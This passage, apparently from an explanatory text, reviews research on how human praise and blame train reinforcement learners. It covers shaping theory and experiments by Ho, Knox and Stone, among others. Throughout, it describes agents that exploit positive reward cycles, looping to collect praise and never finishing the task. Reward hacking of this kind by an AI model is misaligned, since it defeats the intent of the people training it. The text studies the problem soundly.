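| A to B | +1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B to C | +1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C to A | −1 | −4/3 | 1/3 |
| Whole loop | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The fitted ratings gain nothing round the loop, and the remainder carries the whole profit, spread evenly over the three steps.

A rater can produce this triangle without being confused. Someone who thinks B is one point better than A, and C one point better than B, should take away 2 when the agent goes from C to A. But if the rater has only one key for +1 and one for −1, they can take away at most 1.

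Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking. The triangle does well by that standard. The squares of its ratings add up to 3, with 8/3 from the fitted part and only 1/3 from the remainder, so the order from A up to C is believable. But ratings that are good enough to rank the states can still be bad rewards, because a learner that keeps going round the triangle collects a third of a point from the remainder at every step. At a γ of 0.99, that adds up to a discounted total of about 33.

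HodgeRank assumes that reversing a comparison only changes the sign of its rating. People who rate an agent judge the two directions separately, so each direction needs its own entry in the fit. Without discounting, the corridor's ratings of +1 for going to B and 0 for coming back split into fitted ratings of 1/2 and −1/2, with a remainder of 1/2 on each step. With discounting, the fit has to use γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), as in the version of the split that Jenner and colleagues prove.

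### Noise and bias

Some of the remainder may be *noise*, error that varies at random from one rating to the next. The rest is *bias*, error that recurs whenever the person rates the same move. To tell them apart, the tester can have the same person rate each move several times and use the spread between repeats to measure the noise.

If each rating has an independent error with variance σ², noise alone contributes (E − V + 1)σ² on average to the sum of squared remainders in the undiscounted fit. On the dog's map that is 14σ², and the fitted potential absorbs the other 8σ². A sum far above 14σ² suggests bias.

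Without a baseline, noise can look like a serious fault. Skalse and colleagues measured distances between rewards for a simulated arm that reaches for a target. They added random potential-based shaping to one reward function, so the true distance between the original and shaped versions was zero. The estimate from samples was about 0.90, compared with 1.71 between the original reward and its exact opposite. They suggest that the estimate was too high because it summed absolute values, which makes all noise positive.

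Averaging over a hundred raters makes the typical error a tenth as large if their errors are independent, but it doesn't remove bias that the raters share. One six-step loop on the dog's map still had an average total of +1.20 across 39 raters.

Averaging can remove the useful part of the ratings and leave the cycle. Suppose three people rate the triangle with the same two keys, and each presses "good" when the agent moves to a state that person prefers.

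| The person's order, worst to best | A to B | B to C | C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| B, C, A | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| C, A, B | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |

Each person ranks the states in a consistent order. Their disagreements about which state is best cancel when their ratings are averaged, so the potential fitted to the average is flat. All three sets of ratings contain a profit of 1 per lap, and so does the average. If the three people had been able to give exact potential differences, their average would have had the correct form too, with a potential equal to the average of theirs.

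Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles are not always errors. A majority can prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. One person who judges by several criteria can also have cyclic preferences. More careful rating would not remove these cycles.

### What a small miss can cost

Suppose that every rating is within e of the required form:

rating = task reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) + error, with the error between −e and +e.

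The shaping part drops out of any comparison between policies, but the errors do not. Over a whole run, they can raise or lower a policy's return by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ).

Now compare the policy that is best for the task with the policy that is best under the ratings. The ratings may undervalue the former by e / (1 − γ) and overvalue the latter by the same amount. The agent prefers the latter only if its rated return is at least as high, so its true return can be lower by at most

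2e / (1 − γ).

Skalse and colleagues prove the lemmas behind this bound. If every rating is accurate to within 0.05, the loss is at most 1 when γ is 0.9 and at most 10 when γ is 0.99. In a task with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, a guarantee that the agent will lose no more than 10 is useless. To lower the bound to 1 when γ is 0.99, the rater would have to be accurate to within 0.005 on every move, including moves the agent has not tried yet.

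The bound describes the worst case, in which the ratings are too low at every step of the right policy and too high at every step of the wrong one, forever. In many tasks the possible loss is smaller. For example, if the right policy reaches the goal in two steps, the ratings can undervalue it by only about 0.1 in total, and at a γ of 0.99 the possible loss falls from 10 to about 5.1. Nearly all of that loss comes from the wrong policy, because small errors in its ratings can keep adding up for as long as it avoids the goal.

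### Why the agent finds the worst loop

A loop that loses points is usually harmless because the agent can avoid it. The exceptions are tasks that require going in loops: a patrolling robot that loses points on each round scores higher by standing still. If a loop gains points, the agent has an incentive to walk it whenever it is within reach. A penalty that is too harsh in one place therefore doesn't make up for one that is too mild in another, even if the two errors average out to zero. A time limit restricts how often the agent can repeat the loop but doesn't remove the incentive. Ho and colleagues note that an agent with six steps available for the dog's four-step path can fit in one extra trip between two tiles before it enters the house.

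Random errors are enough to create such a loop. Suppose that a rater's ratings on the dog's map are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that a reward model stores these ratings exactly. The map has ten separate trips to a neighbouring tile and back. The agent looks for the trip with the highest total rating, so its error will usually be well above zero even though the average error over the ten is close to zero. The highest of ten random values is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. At a γ of 0.99, repeating that trip forever is worth about 22 points more than it should be. A larger map has more loops, so the largest overestimate will tend to be bigger, which is worse for the task.

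If a person instead rates every step live, the errors differ each time the agent repeats the cycle, so they tend to cancel. A reward model fitted once makes the same errors every time, so noise in the original ratings biases the agent's reward.

Checking the model on more examples of ordinary behaviour may not reveal the problem. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set can show only that a reward function is accurate on one distribution of data, and that optimising the reward changes the distribution. The trained agent may do nothing but repeat a trip that hardly ever occurred in the test set.

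If a hundred people rated every move independently, the expected gain from the best of the ten trips would fall from about 22 points to about 2. But if they all rated both moves of one trip 0.1 too high, repeating that trip would still earn 10 points too many, and adding more raters with the same bias would not reduce the excess.

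## When people use ratings to say which actions are right

People do share biases of this kind. Most praise a learner for every move that is right for the task, even when the learner has undone a move just so it can make it again. Ho and colleagues think people use praise and blame to tell the learner which moves are right, and don't think of them as rewards the learner might collect. They therefore don't attribute the pattern to carelessness alone.

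### Two ways to take a sweet

Suppose the parents of a two-year-old give him a sweet for using the toilet. He could conclude from this that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it is the correct thing to do. If his parents expect the first conclusion, they are offering an incentive, and they have to make sure that nothing else he might do gets him more sweets. If they expect the second, they are giving *action-signalling feedback*, which marks an action as right or wrong and is not meant as a quantity to accumulate.

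Ho and colleagues wrote programs for both kinds of learner. The reward-maximising kind adds up its ratings with a discount, like the agent in the corridor. The signal-reading kind treats the behaviour that the teacher wants as an unknown and uses each rating as evidence about it. In their version, a rating f between −1 and +1 has a probability of

1 / (1 + e⁻²ᶠ) if the move was right, and 1 / (1 + e²ᶠ) if it was wrong.

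A rating of f multiplies the odds that the action was right by e²ᶠ. A rating of +1 multiplies them by about 7.4 and a rating of +0.5 by about 2.7, while a rating of 0 leaves them unchanged. In each state, the learner takes the action that is most likely to be right.

This learner handles the original corridor ratings correctly. In room B it starts with even odds between entering the goal and turning back. One rating of +1 for entering makes the odds 7.4 to 1 in favor of entering, and the 0 for turning back doesn't change them. The praise for going from A to B is evidence only about what to do in room A, so it gives the learner no reason to return there. The calculation doesn't use the discount factor.

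A reward-maximiser that considers only the next rating would also enter the goal, since 1 is more than 0. Ho and colleagues pointed out in their first report on these experiments, in 2015, that the two kinds of learner can differ only if the reward-maximiser takes future feedback into account.

### A loop that a sensible teacher would pay for

For many tasks, nobody could tell from the ratings which kind of learner a teacher has in mind. If the task is to press one lever once, a treat for pressing it works for either kind. In the dog-training task, the dog should follow the path round the garden to the house. The map has several steps and several ways back, so the difference shows in the ratings.

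A teacher might say "good dog" (+0.5) for every right move and "bad dog" (−0.5) for every wrong one as a dog walks the following loop.

| Move | Judgment | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | right | +0.5 |
| Up the path again | right | +0.5 |
| Right, along the top | right | +0.5 |
| Down into the garden | wrong | −0.5 |
| Down, still in the garden | wrong | −0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden to the start | right | +0.5 |
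| Whole loop | | +1.0 |

Every one of these ratings is correct as a comment on the move. Together they pay the dog a full point for going nowhere.

The rating scale ran from −1, a mild electric shock, to +1, a few treats, so teachers could have avoided this. Without discounting, a shock for each of the two garden moves would have exactly cancelled the four words of praise. A teacher could also have given treats only at the house and nothing on the way.

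In Experiment 1a, 40 online workers rated all 24 moves, but the researchers lost one person's data to a technical fault. Each move was made by a different dog from a "school" of 24, and no move began where the previous one had ended, so people had to judge each move by itself. They rated the moves on a slider with marks for a shock, a scolding, nothing, praise and treats.

Raters and researchers may interpret the slider's numbers differently. A rater might feel, for instance, that a shock hurts far more than a treat pleases. So Ho and colleagues also asked what a dog would prefer. Of the 39 people, 35 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. But only 16 thought it would accept a shock to get one treat, and another 16 thought it would rather have neither.

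A loop through the garden counted as a positive reward cycle only if the person's answers implied that a dog would want to take it. Walking back and forth on the path counted only if both moves were rated above zero, so the corridor's +1 and 0 would not have qualified. Even by this cautious standard, 36 of the 39 people produced at least one positive reward cycle.

Taken at face value, the ratings also make looping more rewarding than walking straight to the house. The six-step loop earned +1.20 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.61. At a γ of 0.99, repeating a loop worth 1.20 forever brings in about 20, while a dog that walks straight to the house can earn at most 4, and that requires full treats for all four steps.

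Ho and colleagues worked out the best policy for each person's full set of ratings. At a γ of 0.99, that policy returned to a tile it had already visited in 38 of 39 cases, and the result held across a range of discount factors. The ratings therefore differed from potential-based shaping by enough that a far-sighted learner would learn a different policy.

The average rating over all the moves was −0.03, so the reason here was not a general surplus of praise over blame, which causes problems in other experiments.

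The wording of the scale does not explain the result either. The scale mixed items that seem like incentives, such as a shock and a treat, with items that seem like comments, such as "bad dog" and "good dog", which might have confused people. In Experiment 1b, the researchers gave 40 people a purely physical scale, from a shock and a tap to a rub and a biscuit, and another 40 a purely verbal one, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group produced a positive reward cycle. The ratings also showed no detectable difference between the groups.

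### Rating the place instead of the move

Some people who produced a cycle were not marking moves as right or wrong. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by the similarity of their ratings and found two large clusters. The 15 people in one cluster praised moves that served the task and blamed those that did not, as the signalling account predicts. The 16 in the other rated the kind of tile the dog stepped onto. They praised the dog for stepping onto the path, even when it was walking away from the house, and blamed it for stepping into the garden. The other eight people fell into smaller groups.

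The cluster sizes depend somewhat on the method. Ho and colleagues had earlier used a different measure of similarity and found two clusters of 17 people, with five people left over. Only one person in the sample, one of those five, gave ratings that looked designed for a dog that maximises reward.

Rating actions by the kind of place they lead to is worse for a reward-maximiser than rating them by correctness. A dog that gets +0.5 whenever it steps onto a path tile can earn that at every step by walking up and down the path. In shaping notation, such a rater gives something like Φ(next state) without subtracting Φ(current state).

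This feedback isn't ideal for a learner that treats praise as a sign of which action is right, either. If the dog gets equal praise for continuing towards the house and for turning round, it can't tell from the praise which is right. So this cluster is good evidence that people don't give feedback as an incentive, but weaker evidence that they use it to mark correct actions.

Most of these raters knew what the task was. The researchers had asked everyone to describe it before it began, and 11 of the 16 mentioned the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these 11 may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or that they expected the dog to see the difference between path and garden and to generalise from it. Teaching in stages is reasonable with a real dog, but these raters saw only one move from each of 24 separate dogs, so they could never reach the later stages. That may have made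 this pattern look more common than it is in ordinary training.

### Praise that fades

Experiment 2 replaced the school with one dog that seemed to learn, because incentives that are faulty at the start could still become correct by the end. The dog's moves were actually fixed in advance and were the same for everyone. In Experiment 2a, the dog improved over five days, walked the path perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walked the six-step loop on day 8. All 37 people whose data the researchers could use rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback.

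On day 8, the loop still earned +0.67 on average, and Ho and colleagues report that the total was positive for 24 of the 37 people. Praise for the three right moves before the house had been falling by about 0.03 a day but still averaged about 0.65.

A teacher may need to see more than two perfect days before they stop giving treats. In Experiment 2b, 41 people saw seven perfect days in a row before the dog walked the loop on day 12. By then, praise for the intermediate moves had fallen to about 0.43, and the loop earned +0.19 on average, not distinguishable from zero.

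The average total was close to zero, but the individual totals suggest that longer training does not lead people to balanced ratings. The standard deviation between people was about 1.2, roughly the same as in Experiment 1a, so large gains and large losses offset each other in the average. Ho's thesis on the same series of experiments, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, reports that the loop still gave a net gain for 21 of the 41 people. Only 17 people reliably reduced their ratings over the perfect days, and only three of those stopped rewarding the dog altogether. The dog also walked just one loop, so other loops may still have given a net gain.

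Ho and colleagues note that the shaping theorem extends to feedback that changes over time, so praise can safely fade if the penalty for going back shrinks with it. But neither of the two accounts predicts that praise will fade. A right move is as right on day 12 as on day 2, so a teacher who only wanted to mark correctness would have no reason to praise it less. Perhaps people feel that the dog no longer needs to be told, in which case a rating depends on what the learner already knows as well as on the move.

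### Teaching a dog that wants the treats

For Experiment 3, the researchers gave people dogs that really learned. Each of three studies had 180 participants, 30 for each of six learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms treated people's feedback as signals. One started with equal probability on all 2,592 possible policies, and the other was limited to the 398 that would be best if each tile carried a reward of +1, 0 or −1.

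The other four maximised reward. Two learned by trial and error, and two had the map and planned ahead. In each pair, one assigned neutral values to untried moves and the other assigned them optimistically high values. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each, just long enough for one lap of the loop and a walk to the house.

All six algorithms, including the two that read signals, could learn the task in that time. Ho and colleagues checked this with simulated teachers that rewarded only the final step into the house and punished walking backwards and entering the garden. When the simulated teachers instead praised each right move and blamed each wrong one, mainly the two signal-reading algorithms learned.

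Human teachers got much the same results as the simulated signallers. They taught the signal-reading dogs to go to the house. They generally taught the reward-maximising dogs to stay on the path, but many of those dogs then walked up and down it, or went through the garden and came back for more praise. The planning dogs were harder to teach than the trial-and-error dogs in all three studies, and optimistic dogs were harder to teach than neutral ones in the first two. Planning and optimism both help a learner find the most rewarding behaviour, so people tended to have the least success teaching the algorithms that were best at maximising the reward people gave them.

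A teacher who saw the dog turning back for more praise could have stopped praising the steps it repeated. Ho and colleagues looked for this but did not find it. In all three studies, the reward-maximising dogs got no less praise on average for the intermediate steps than the signal-reading dogs. In the first study, the planning dogs got slightly more than the trial-and-error dogs.

The main result was the same in all three studies, though they differed in ways that might have mattered. In the first, the dogs made a random move a fifth of the time, which could have hidden what they were trying to do. In the second, they always did what they currently judged best. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old called Alex, who had muddy feet and had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Its ratings ran from harsh scolding to high praise.

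### A message, or a short-sighted learner?

These results rule out the idea that people give well-designed incentives to a far-sighted learner. But people may still intend praise as an incentive and imagine a learner that looks only one step ahead, which would need praise for each right move. The ratings in Experiment 1, and most of those in Experiment 3, would look the same whether people were giving incentives to such a learner or saying which actions are right.

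People's answers about what dogs prefer are only partial evidence against this explanation. People believed that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises later. But they were judging a finished sequence, and a person can believe this without expecting the dog to plan a route with that trade-off in mind.

Chuang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, studied what people assume about a Q-learner, which learns by trial and error and keeps a table of estimates. They computed how an ideal teacher would choose its feedback and compared people with that teacher. People taught fairly efficiently when the learner had a small discount factor and a high learning rate, so that each rating changed its estimates a lot. This result fits the idea of a short-sighted learner well, but it also fits signalling, because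 such a learner roughly follows the latest feedback.

Other experiments support the idea that feedback is a message. According to *Punishment*, people expect a punishment that leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that does harm, provided that it communicates its message, and in some situations they prefer it. If so, they care less about the size of a punishment than potential-based shaping requires, because a punishment has to be the right size to cancel the earlier praise.

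*Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) tested whether ratings depend on what the learner seems to believe. In the experiment, 243 people tried to help a partner find one target among 64 objects, and could only give ratings from "very bad" to "very good". The objects differed in six features, such as shape and colour. The partner was really a program. Its third choice matched the target in shape and colour. Its fourth choice also matched in two features, but which two depended on the version of the program.

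| What the fourth choice kept | Average rating (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| The shape, right on the last two choices | −0.27 |
| The colour, right on the last choice only | −0.93 |
| Neither, but two new features were right | −1.32 |

All three choices were worth one point and equally close to the target, so a teacher who rated objects by worth or closeness would have rated them the same. Sarin and Cushman conclude that people wanted the learner to hold on to what it had already been told before trying anything new.

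Another possible explanation, which Sarin and Cushman acknowledge, is that shape and colour stand out more than the other features. The feature that the learner kept from the start was always the shape. A potential that gave shape more weight than colour, and colour more than the rest, would produce the same order. An experiment that varied which feature came first could distinguish between the explanations.

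Which account is right matters little for the question of whether people's ratings are potential-based, because a far-sighted learner that adds up the ratings will go wrong under either one.

### Why a signal may teach better

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that using ratings to signal which actions are right is the better method. They attribute the mistake in these results to a learner that treats a teacher like any other source of reward, rather than to the people giving feedback.

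The argument rests on the difference between reward and value. Eating honey is rewarding, while opening the jar is valuable only because it leads to eating honey. Values along a route therefore have to agree with one another. If reaching into the jar is the only way to get the honey, a person can't sensibly value opening the jar highly and reaching into it not at all. Rewards don't have to agree in this way, since a food can taste delicious now and cause nausea later.

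Suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to cross its cage and peck a button, and feeds it for every step toward the button. If the pigeon treated the food as information about value, it would infer that something good lay ahead and have no reason to turn back. But if it treats the food as reward, it can get more food by stepping back and approaching again.

The trainer can prevent this by punishing steps away, but that takes a lot of work. Each reward requires several punishments elsewhere, and the trainer has to watch for everything the pigeon might try at each stage and work out how large the punishment should be. The work grows with the size of the map. A signaller only has to know whether the last move was a good one.

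Ho and colleagues see further advantages once the teacher leaves. A girl who shares her toys only for her father's praise should stop sharing when the praise stops. If she took the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, she learns nothing new when it stops, so she can keep sharing and may discover that it brings friends. They cite an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, they still ate more of it than children who had received no rewards.

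People can also learn about several actions from a single signal. When a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair beside the kitchen counter, where a knife is lying, he can work out that the counter and the knife are off limits too, because all three are part of one plan. And if a learner knows that a teacher praises only the best action available, the learner can infer from praise for one action that none of the alternatives is better.

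These advantages depend on a learner that can infer what its teacher intends. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that children can do this comes mostly from studies of imitation and of learning from demonstrations. An ordinary reinforcement learner cannot do it, although engineers have built programs that interpret feedback as a signal of the teacher's intent.

Experiment 3 also limits the argument, because the simulated teachers that gave rewards only at the house taught every kind of dog. On a small map, then, plain incentives are easy to give and safer. They are weaker on large maps, where a learner needs help along the way.

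### Do not, or cannot?

The experiments show what people do when nobody tells them how the learner works. Several features of their design make it hard to infer from this whether people *could* give ratings that cancel out.

One limitation is the map, which Ho and colleagues say they designed so that a reasonable signalling strategy would create a positive reward cycle. The figure of 38 out of 39 therefore applies to this map or others like it, and is not an estimate of how often ratings go wrong in general. In a task where the learner can't retrace its steps, the same people rating in the same way might do no harm.

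The participants were online workers, and those in Experiment 1a received a dollar each. They still paid attention. In Experiment 2a, people's estimates of the dog's ability from day to day had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. In Experiments 2 and 3, they also had a reason to care, because they expected a bonus if the dog did well on its own afterwards. But the instructions did not mention that a dog might add up its treats and plan to get more, so people had to discover this from at most a hundred moves.

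Experience with real animals does not seem to give people the missing knowledge. In Experiment 1a, Ho found that people with more experience of dogs rewarded the six-step loop slightly more. In Experiment 2a, dog owners gave the loop an average reward of 1.16, compared with 0.44 from other people. In Experiment 2b, people who had trained dogs reduced their praise more than others did once the task was learned, but they did not reward the loop reliably less. These comparisons are small, and Ho made many of them, so no single one is strong evidence. If real dogs treat praise partly as a signal, living with one would teach an owner that signalling works.

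Ho and colleagues remark that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. The designers of the bicycle task made this mistake, but they recognised it once they saw the bicycle going in circles. Some of Ho's participants seem to have done the same.

The evidence for that comes from a study in Ho's thesis in which the dogs never moved at random. Ho counted how many people got their dog to walk the path perfectly on at least one day.

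| Learner | People with at least one perfect day |
|---|---|
| Signal-reading, all policies equally likely at first | 31 of 31 |
| Signal-reading, policies based on rewards for tiles | 26 of 28 |
| Trial and error, neutral | 26 of 30 |
| Planning, neutral | 21 of 30 |
| Planning, optimistic | 10 of 25 |
| Trial and error, optimistic | 2 of 30 |

The planning dogs are the most informative. A planner that never moves at random takes the perfect route only if, by its current estimates, no other route would earn more reward. So for at least one day, 21 of 30 people gave a neutral planner ratings under which finishing was as good as any other option it knew of. Some of them said afterwards that they had noticed the dog trying to get more rewards and had cut back. Ho aligned their ratings by the day of the dog's first success and found that praise for the intermediate steps had dropped beforehand,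 enough to eliminate the cycles.

This seems to contradict the later finding that people do not cut praise when a dog exploits it, but the two analyses differ. The later one averages over everyone, including those who never succeeded, and compares the kinds of learner with each other. The thesis looks only at people who succeeded and traces what came before. Since praise tends to fade anyway, some of these people may have removed the cycles without noticing them. It seems that some people can adapt when the dog's behaviour makes its motives clear, but most either don't or do so too weakly to shift the average. Ho saw no such change of strategy when the dogs also made random moves.

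People who said they would take a 15 per cent chance of a million dollars over a guaranteed $500 were also more likely to succeed with a reward-maximising dog. Ho treats this as a sign that changing strategy takes deliberate thought. The finding is one result among several measures of individual difference, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Instructing people would be a more direct test. Researchers could tell one group that the dog counts its treats and will repeat any round trip that leaves it with more of them, tell another group nothing, and give both the same map. Ho and colleagues leave open whether some contexts can "prompt people to adapt and take a purely reward-maximizing stance", and they did not try to prompt that stance in any of their experiments.

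Even if teachers clearly succeeded in removing a cycle, we would still need to check how, because there is more than one way to do it. Ho reports that the successful teachers gave less praise along the way, which makes circling unrewarding by withdrawing the help that praise provides. Potential-based ratings keep the praise for going forward and take it back when the learner retreats. The experiments did not require teachers to show that they could do this.

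## When praise outweighs blame

The people who rated the dogs gave about as much blame as praise, yet almost all of their ratings contained a profitable cycle. When people watch a program learn, they usually give more praise than blame, which makes such cycles more likely. Knox and Stone studied this effect in papers from 2012 and 2013 and in a longer 2014 article, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

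### How much more praise people give

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a character in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. The teachers could send a rating between −1 and +1 at any time. On average, 69.8 per cent of a person's ratings were positive. Most people (16 of the 18, according to Knox and Stone) already gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so her progress doesn't explain the positive ratings.

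They also checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier studies, 27 of them to play Tetris and 19 to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave them more praise than blame.

In these studies, the agent's behaviour depended partly on the ratings. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) used recordings, which the ratings couldn't affect. Fourteen people rated a robot arm moving a soft toy. The robot had one of two faces, and the recordings showed two successful attempts and two failures with each. The average ratio of praise to blame was 2.65 with a cute face and 1.71 with a plainer one. The difference could be chance (p = 0.061), but people gave more praise than blame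 to both. A failed attempt can contain many good movements, so this doesn't show that people praised the failures themselves.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may praise a learner to motivate it, or may stop blaming it when blame seems to have no effect. MacQuarrie (2012) summarises two follow-up experiments that fit these explanations. When people could also direct a rating at Sophie herself, praise and blame evened out. When Sophie could undo a bad action, people felt less ignored.

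Some of the praise was also about future actions. Fifteen of the 18 people rated an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to tell Sophie what to pick up next. A program that credits every rating to something the agent has already done will reward the wrong action in these cases.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists people's tendency to give more praise than blame as an established bias, but the size of this bias depends on the task and on how people give their ratings.

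### Why a surplus leaves a cycle

Suppose an agent wanders for 300 steps on a map of 30 squares without reaching the goal. If we cut every loop from its route, the remaining path has at most 29 steps, because it can't visit any square twice. So at least 271 of the 300 steps belong to loops.

Suppose also that the trainer gives at most one point per step and an average of half a point, for a total of 150. The leftover path can account for at most 29 of those points, so the loops account for at least 121, and at least one loop must have a positive total. If a reward model reproduces the trainer's average rating for each move, the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating that loop.

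The reverse doesn't hold, because a trainer who gives more blame than praise overall can still give more praise than blame in one loop.

As in the corridor, how much harm the loop does depends on γ. If every step earns half a point, never finishing is worth 50 at a γ of 0.99 but only about 1.7 at 0.7, which a trainer with a one-point key could beat by pressing twice when the agent finishes. (A formula in the 2012 paper by Knox and Stone has 100 instead of 50, although the text beside it has the correct figure.)

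### TAMER and VI-TAMER

Knox and Stone tested this with programs built on TAMER, which fits a model to a person's ratings. In Knox and Stone (2009), *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, a TAMER agent repeats four operations:

1. It collects any ratings the trainer has given since the last step.
2. It compares them with the rating its model predicted, and adjusts the model by a fraction of the difference.
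3. It predicts the rating for each action available in its current state.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

People take time to react, so a key press may be a reaction to an action several steps back. In the car task, a step lasts about 0.15 seconds. The agent therefore divides each rating among recent steps, according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. For the car, it treats all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

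A TAMER agent has a γ of 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before rating it, so the agent doesn't need to add up future ratings. They wrote that a person's feedback is "not an exact replacement" for an ordinary reward function. Agents trained by nine people learned quickly, clearing an average of about 66 lines in their third game of Tetris. Most published programs had learned almost nothing by that point.

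A uniform surplus of praise does not harm such an agent. Adding half a point to every rating raises the predictions for all actions in a state equally, so the same action still has the highest prediction.

Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER to study agents that look further ahead. It fits the same kind of model but chooses actions by planning. The agent has a map of the task and estimates the value of each state by *value iteration*, a standard planning method that repeatedly applies the equation for the best policy's values, here with predicted ratings as the reward. In their grid task, the agent updated every state about 40 times during each 0.8-second step, while another part of the program kept fitting the model to new ratings. The agent's plan therefore caught up with a change in the ratings within a few steps. If it still failed to reach the goal, the likely cause was the reward it was maximising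 rather than poor planning.

This version also trains the model on steps without a key press, which it rates 0. A trainer who praises progress and says nothing when the agent retreats therefore produces the same flaw as the corridor ratings.

### Nineteen drivers' ratings

The first experiment reused the ratings from the 19 people who had trained the car. The car starts between two hills and is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each person's ratings. They then held each model fixed and trained new agents on it at 15 values of γ, for 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps each.

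With a γ of 1, the agents trained on all 19 models never reached the top in the last 500 attempts, the worst possible result. With a γ of 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19. The agents did learn from the ratings, because on every model they collected more predicted human reward per attempt at a γ of 1 than at a γ of 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at a γ of 1, and each drove round roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

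Many of these agents drove well at first, then got worse as they trained longer and became better at collecting praise. The agents that Harutyunyan and colleagues trained with a fixed bonus on a grid got worse in much the same way.

Knox and Stone point out a weakness in this experiment. The 19 people had trained agents with a γ of 0, for which praising each good move works well. They never saw a far-sighted agent exploit their ratings, so they had no chance to correct their feedback.

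### Forty-two trainers and a live agent

Trainers had that chance in the second experiment. People recruited online taught a simulated robot frog to find water on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They could press the reward or punishment key faster to send a stronger signal. The instructions compared the job to training a dog. Trainers whose robots ranked in the top half earned 25 per cent more.

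Knox and Stone randomly assigned each trainer a VI-TAMER agent with one of five values of γ. Training ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. They excluded some trainers, such as those who gave almost no feedback, which left 42.

Agents succeeded less often as γ rose. The share that reached the water all five times was significantly lower at a γ of 1 than at 0 (p = 0.0006), and also lower at 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between 0.7 and 0 could easily be due to chance.

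At each value of γ, the agents that never reached the water had all received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than the agents that did. Failure probably didn't cause the extra praise, since a failing agent would normally get more punishment. The pattern makes sense if the praise was keeping agents from the goal.

Knox and Stone then searched the final reward models for loops with a positive total.

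| γ during training | Trainers | Final models with a positive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 35 |

Thirty-five out of 42 is 83.3 per cent. Two other figures appear in later summaries of this experiment, and both seem to be mistakes. The preview in the 2014 article has 86.6 per cent, which doesn't correspond to any whole number of trainers out of 42, while the body of the article has 83.3. The 2013 paper has 66.7 per cent, which is the share of trainers who gave more praise than punishment.

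All ten models from the trainers with a γ of 0 contained a positive cycle, yet this group had the best results. The search counted loops that would give a positive total reward at a γ of 1, but these agents considered only the next rating. So the figure of 35 out of 42 measures how often people's ratings contain a positive cycle, not how many agents got stuck in one.

About half of the trainers who gave more punishment than praise still left a positive cycle. The seven models without a positive cycle all came from people who gave less than 0.63 points of praise for every point of punishment. Most people use a much higher ratio of praise to punishment, and some of the trainers below 0.63 may have avoided cycles only because they punished nearly everything.

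### Whether trainers adjust

Trainers did respond to the agent they were training. All ten whose agent had a γ of 0 gave more praise than punishment, but most of those whose agent had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. Knox and Stone assigned the agents at random, so the agents' behaviour probably caused the difference. One trainer, whose agent had a γ of 0.9, reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

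Trainers also adjusted their feedback in other studies. The people who taught Sophie gave more ratings per action as training went on, and Thomaz and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that their feedback was helping. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people's ratings of the same action depended on how well the learner had behaved before.

But trainers can adjust to an agent more easily than they can remove positive cycles from their feedback. A trainer who sees the frog wandering can tell that something is wrong and punish it more. To remove a cycle, the trainer has to work out which loop gives a net positive reward and how large that reward is. Five of the seven people whose agents had a γ of 1 still had a positive cycle in their ratings at the end, even though their agents were the most likely to exploit it. The trainers had only a few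 minutes, including practice, so people with more time might do better.

A cruder way to succeed is to punish everything. If the agent loses a point at each step until it reaches the water, it will take the shortest route there. A designer could even force this by making both keys negative. Knox and Stone reject the idea because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a success. If the map also has a pit nearer than the water, and falling in ends the episode, an agent punished at every step should jump into the pit.

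Removing praise also removes information. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) surveys systems that read feedback from people's brain signals, most of which detect only reactions to errors. It notes that leaving out praise could prevent positive cycles but might make complex tasks harder to learn, because people use praise and blame in different ways.

### What a short-sighted agent gives up

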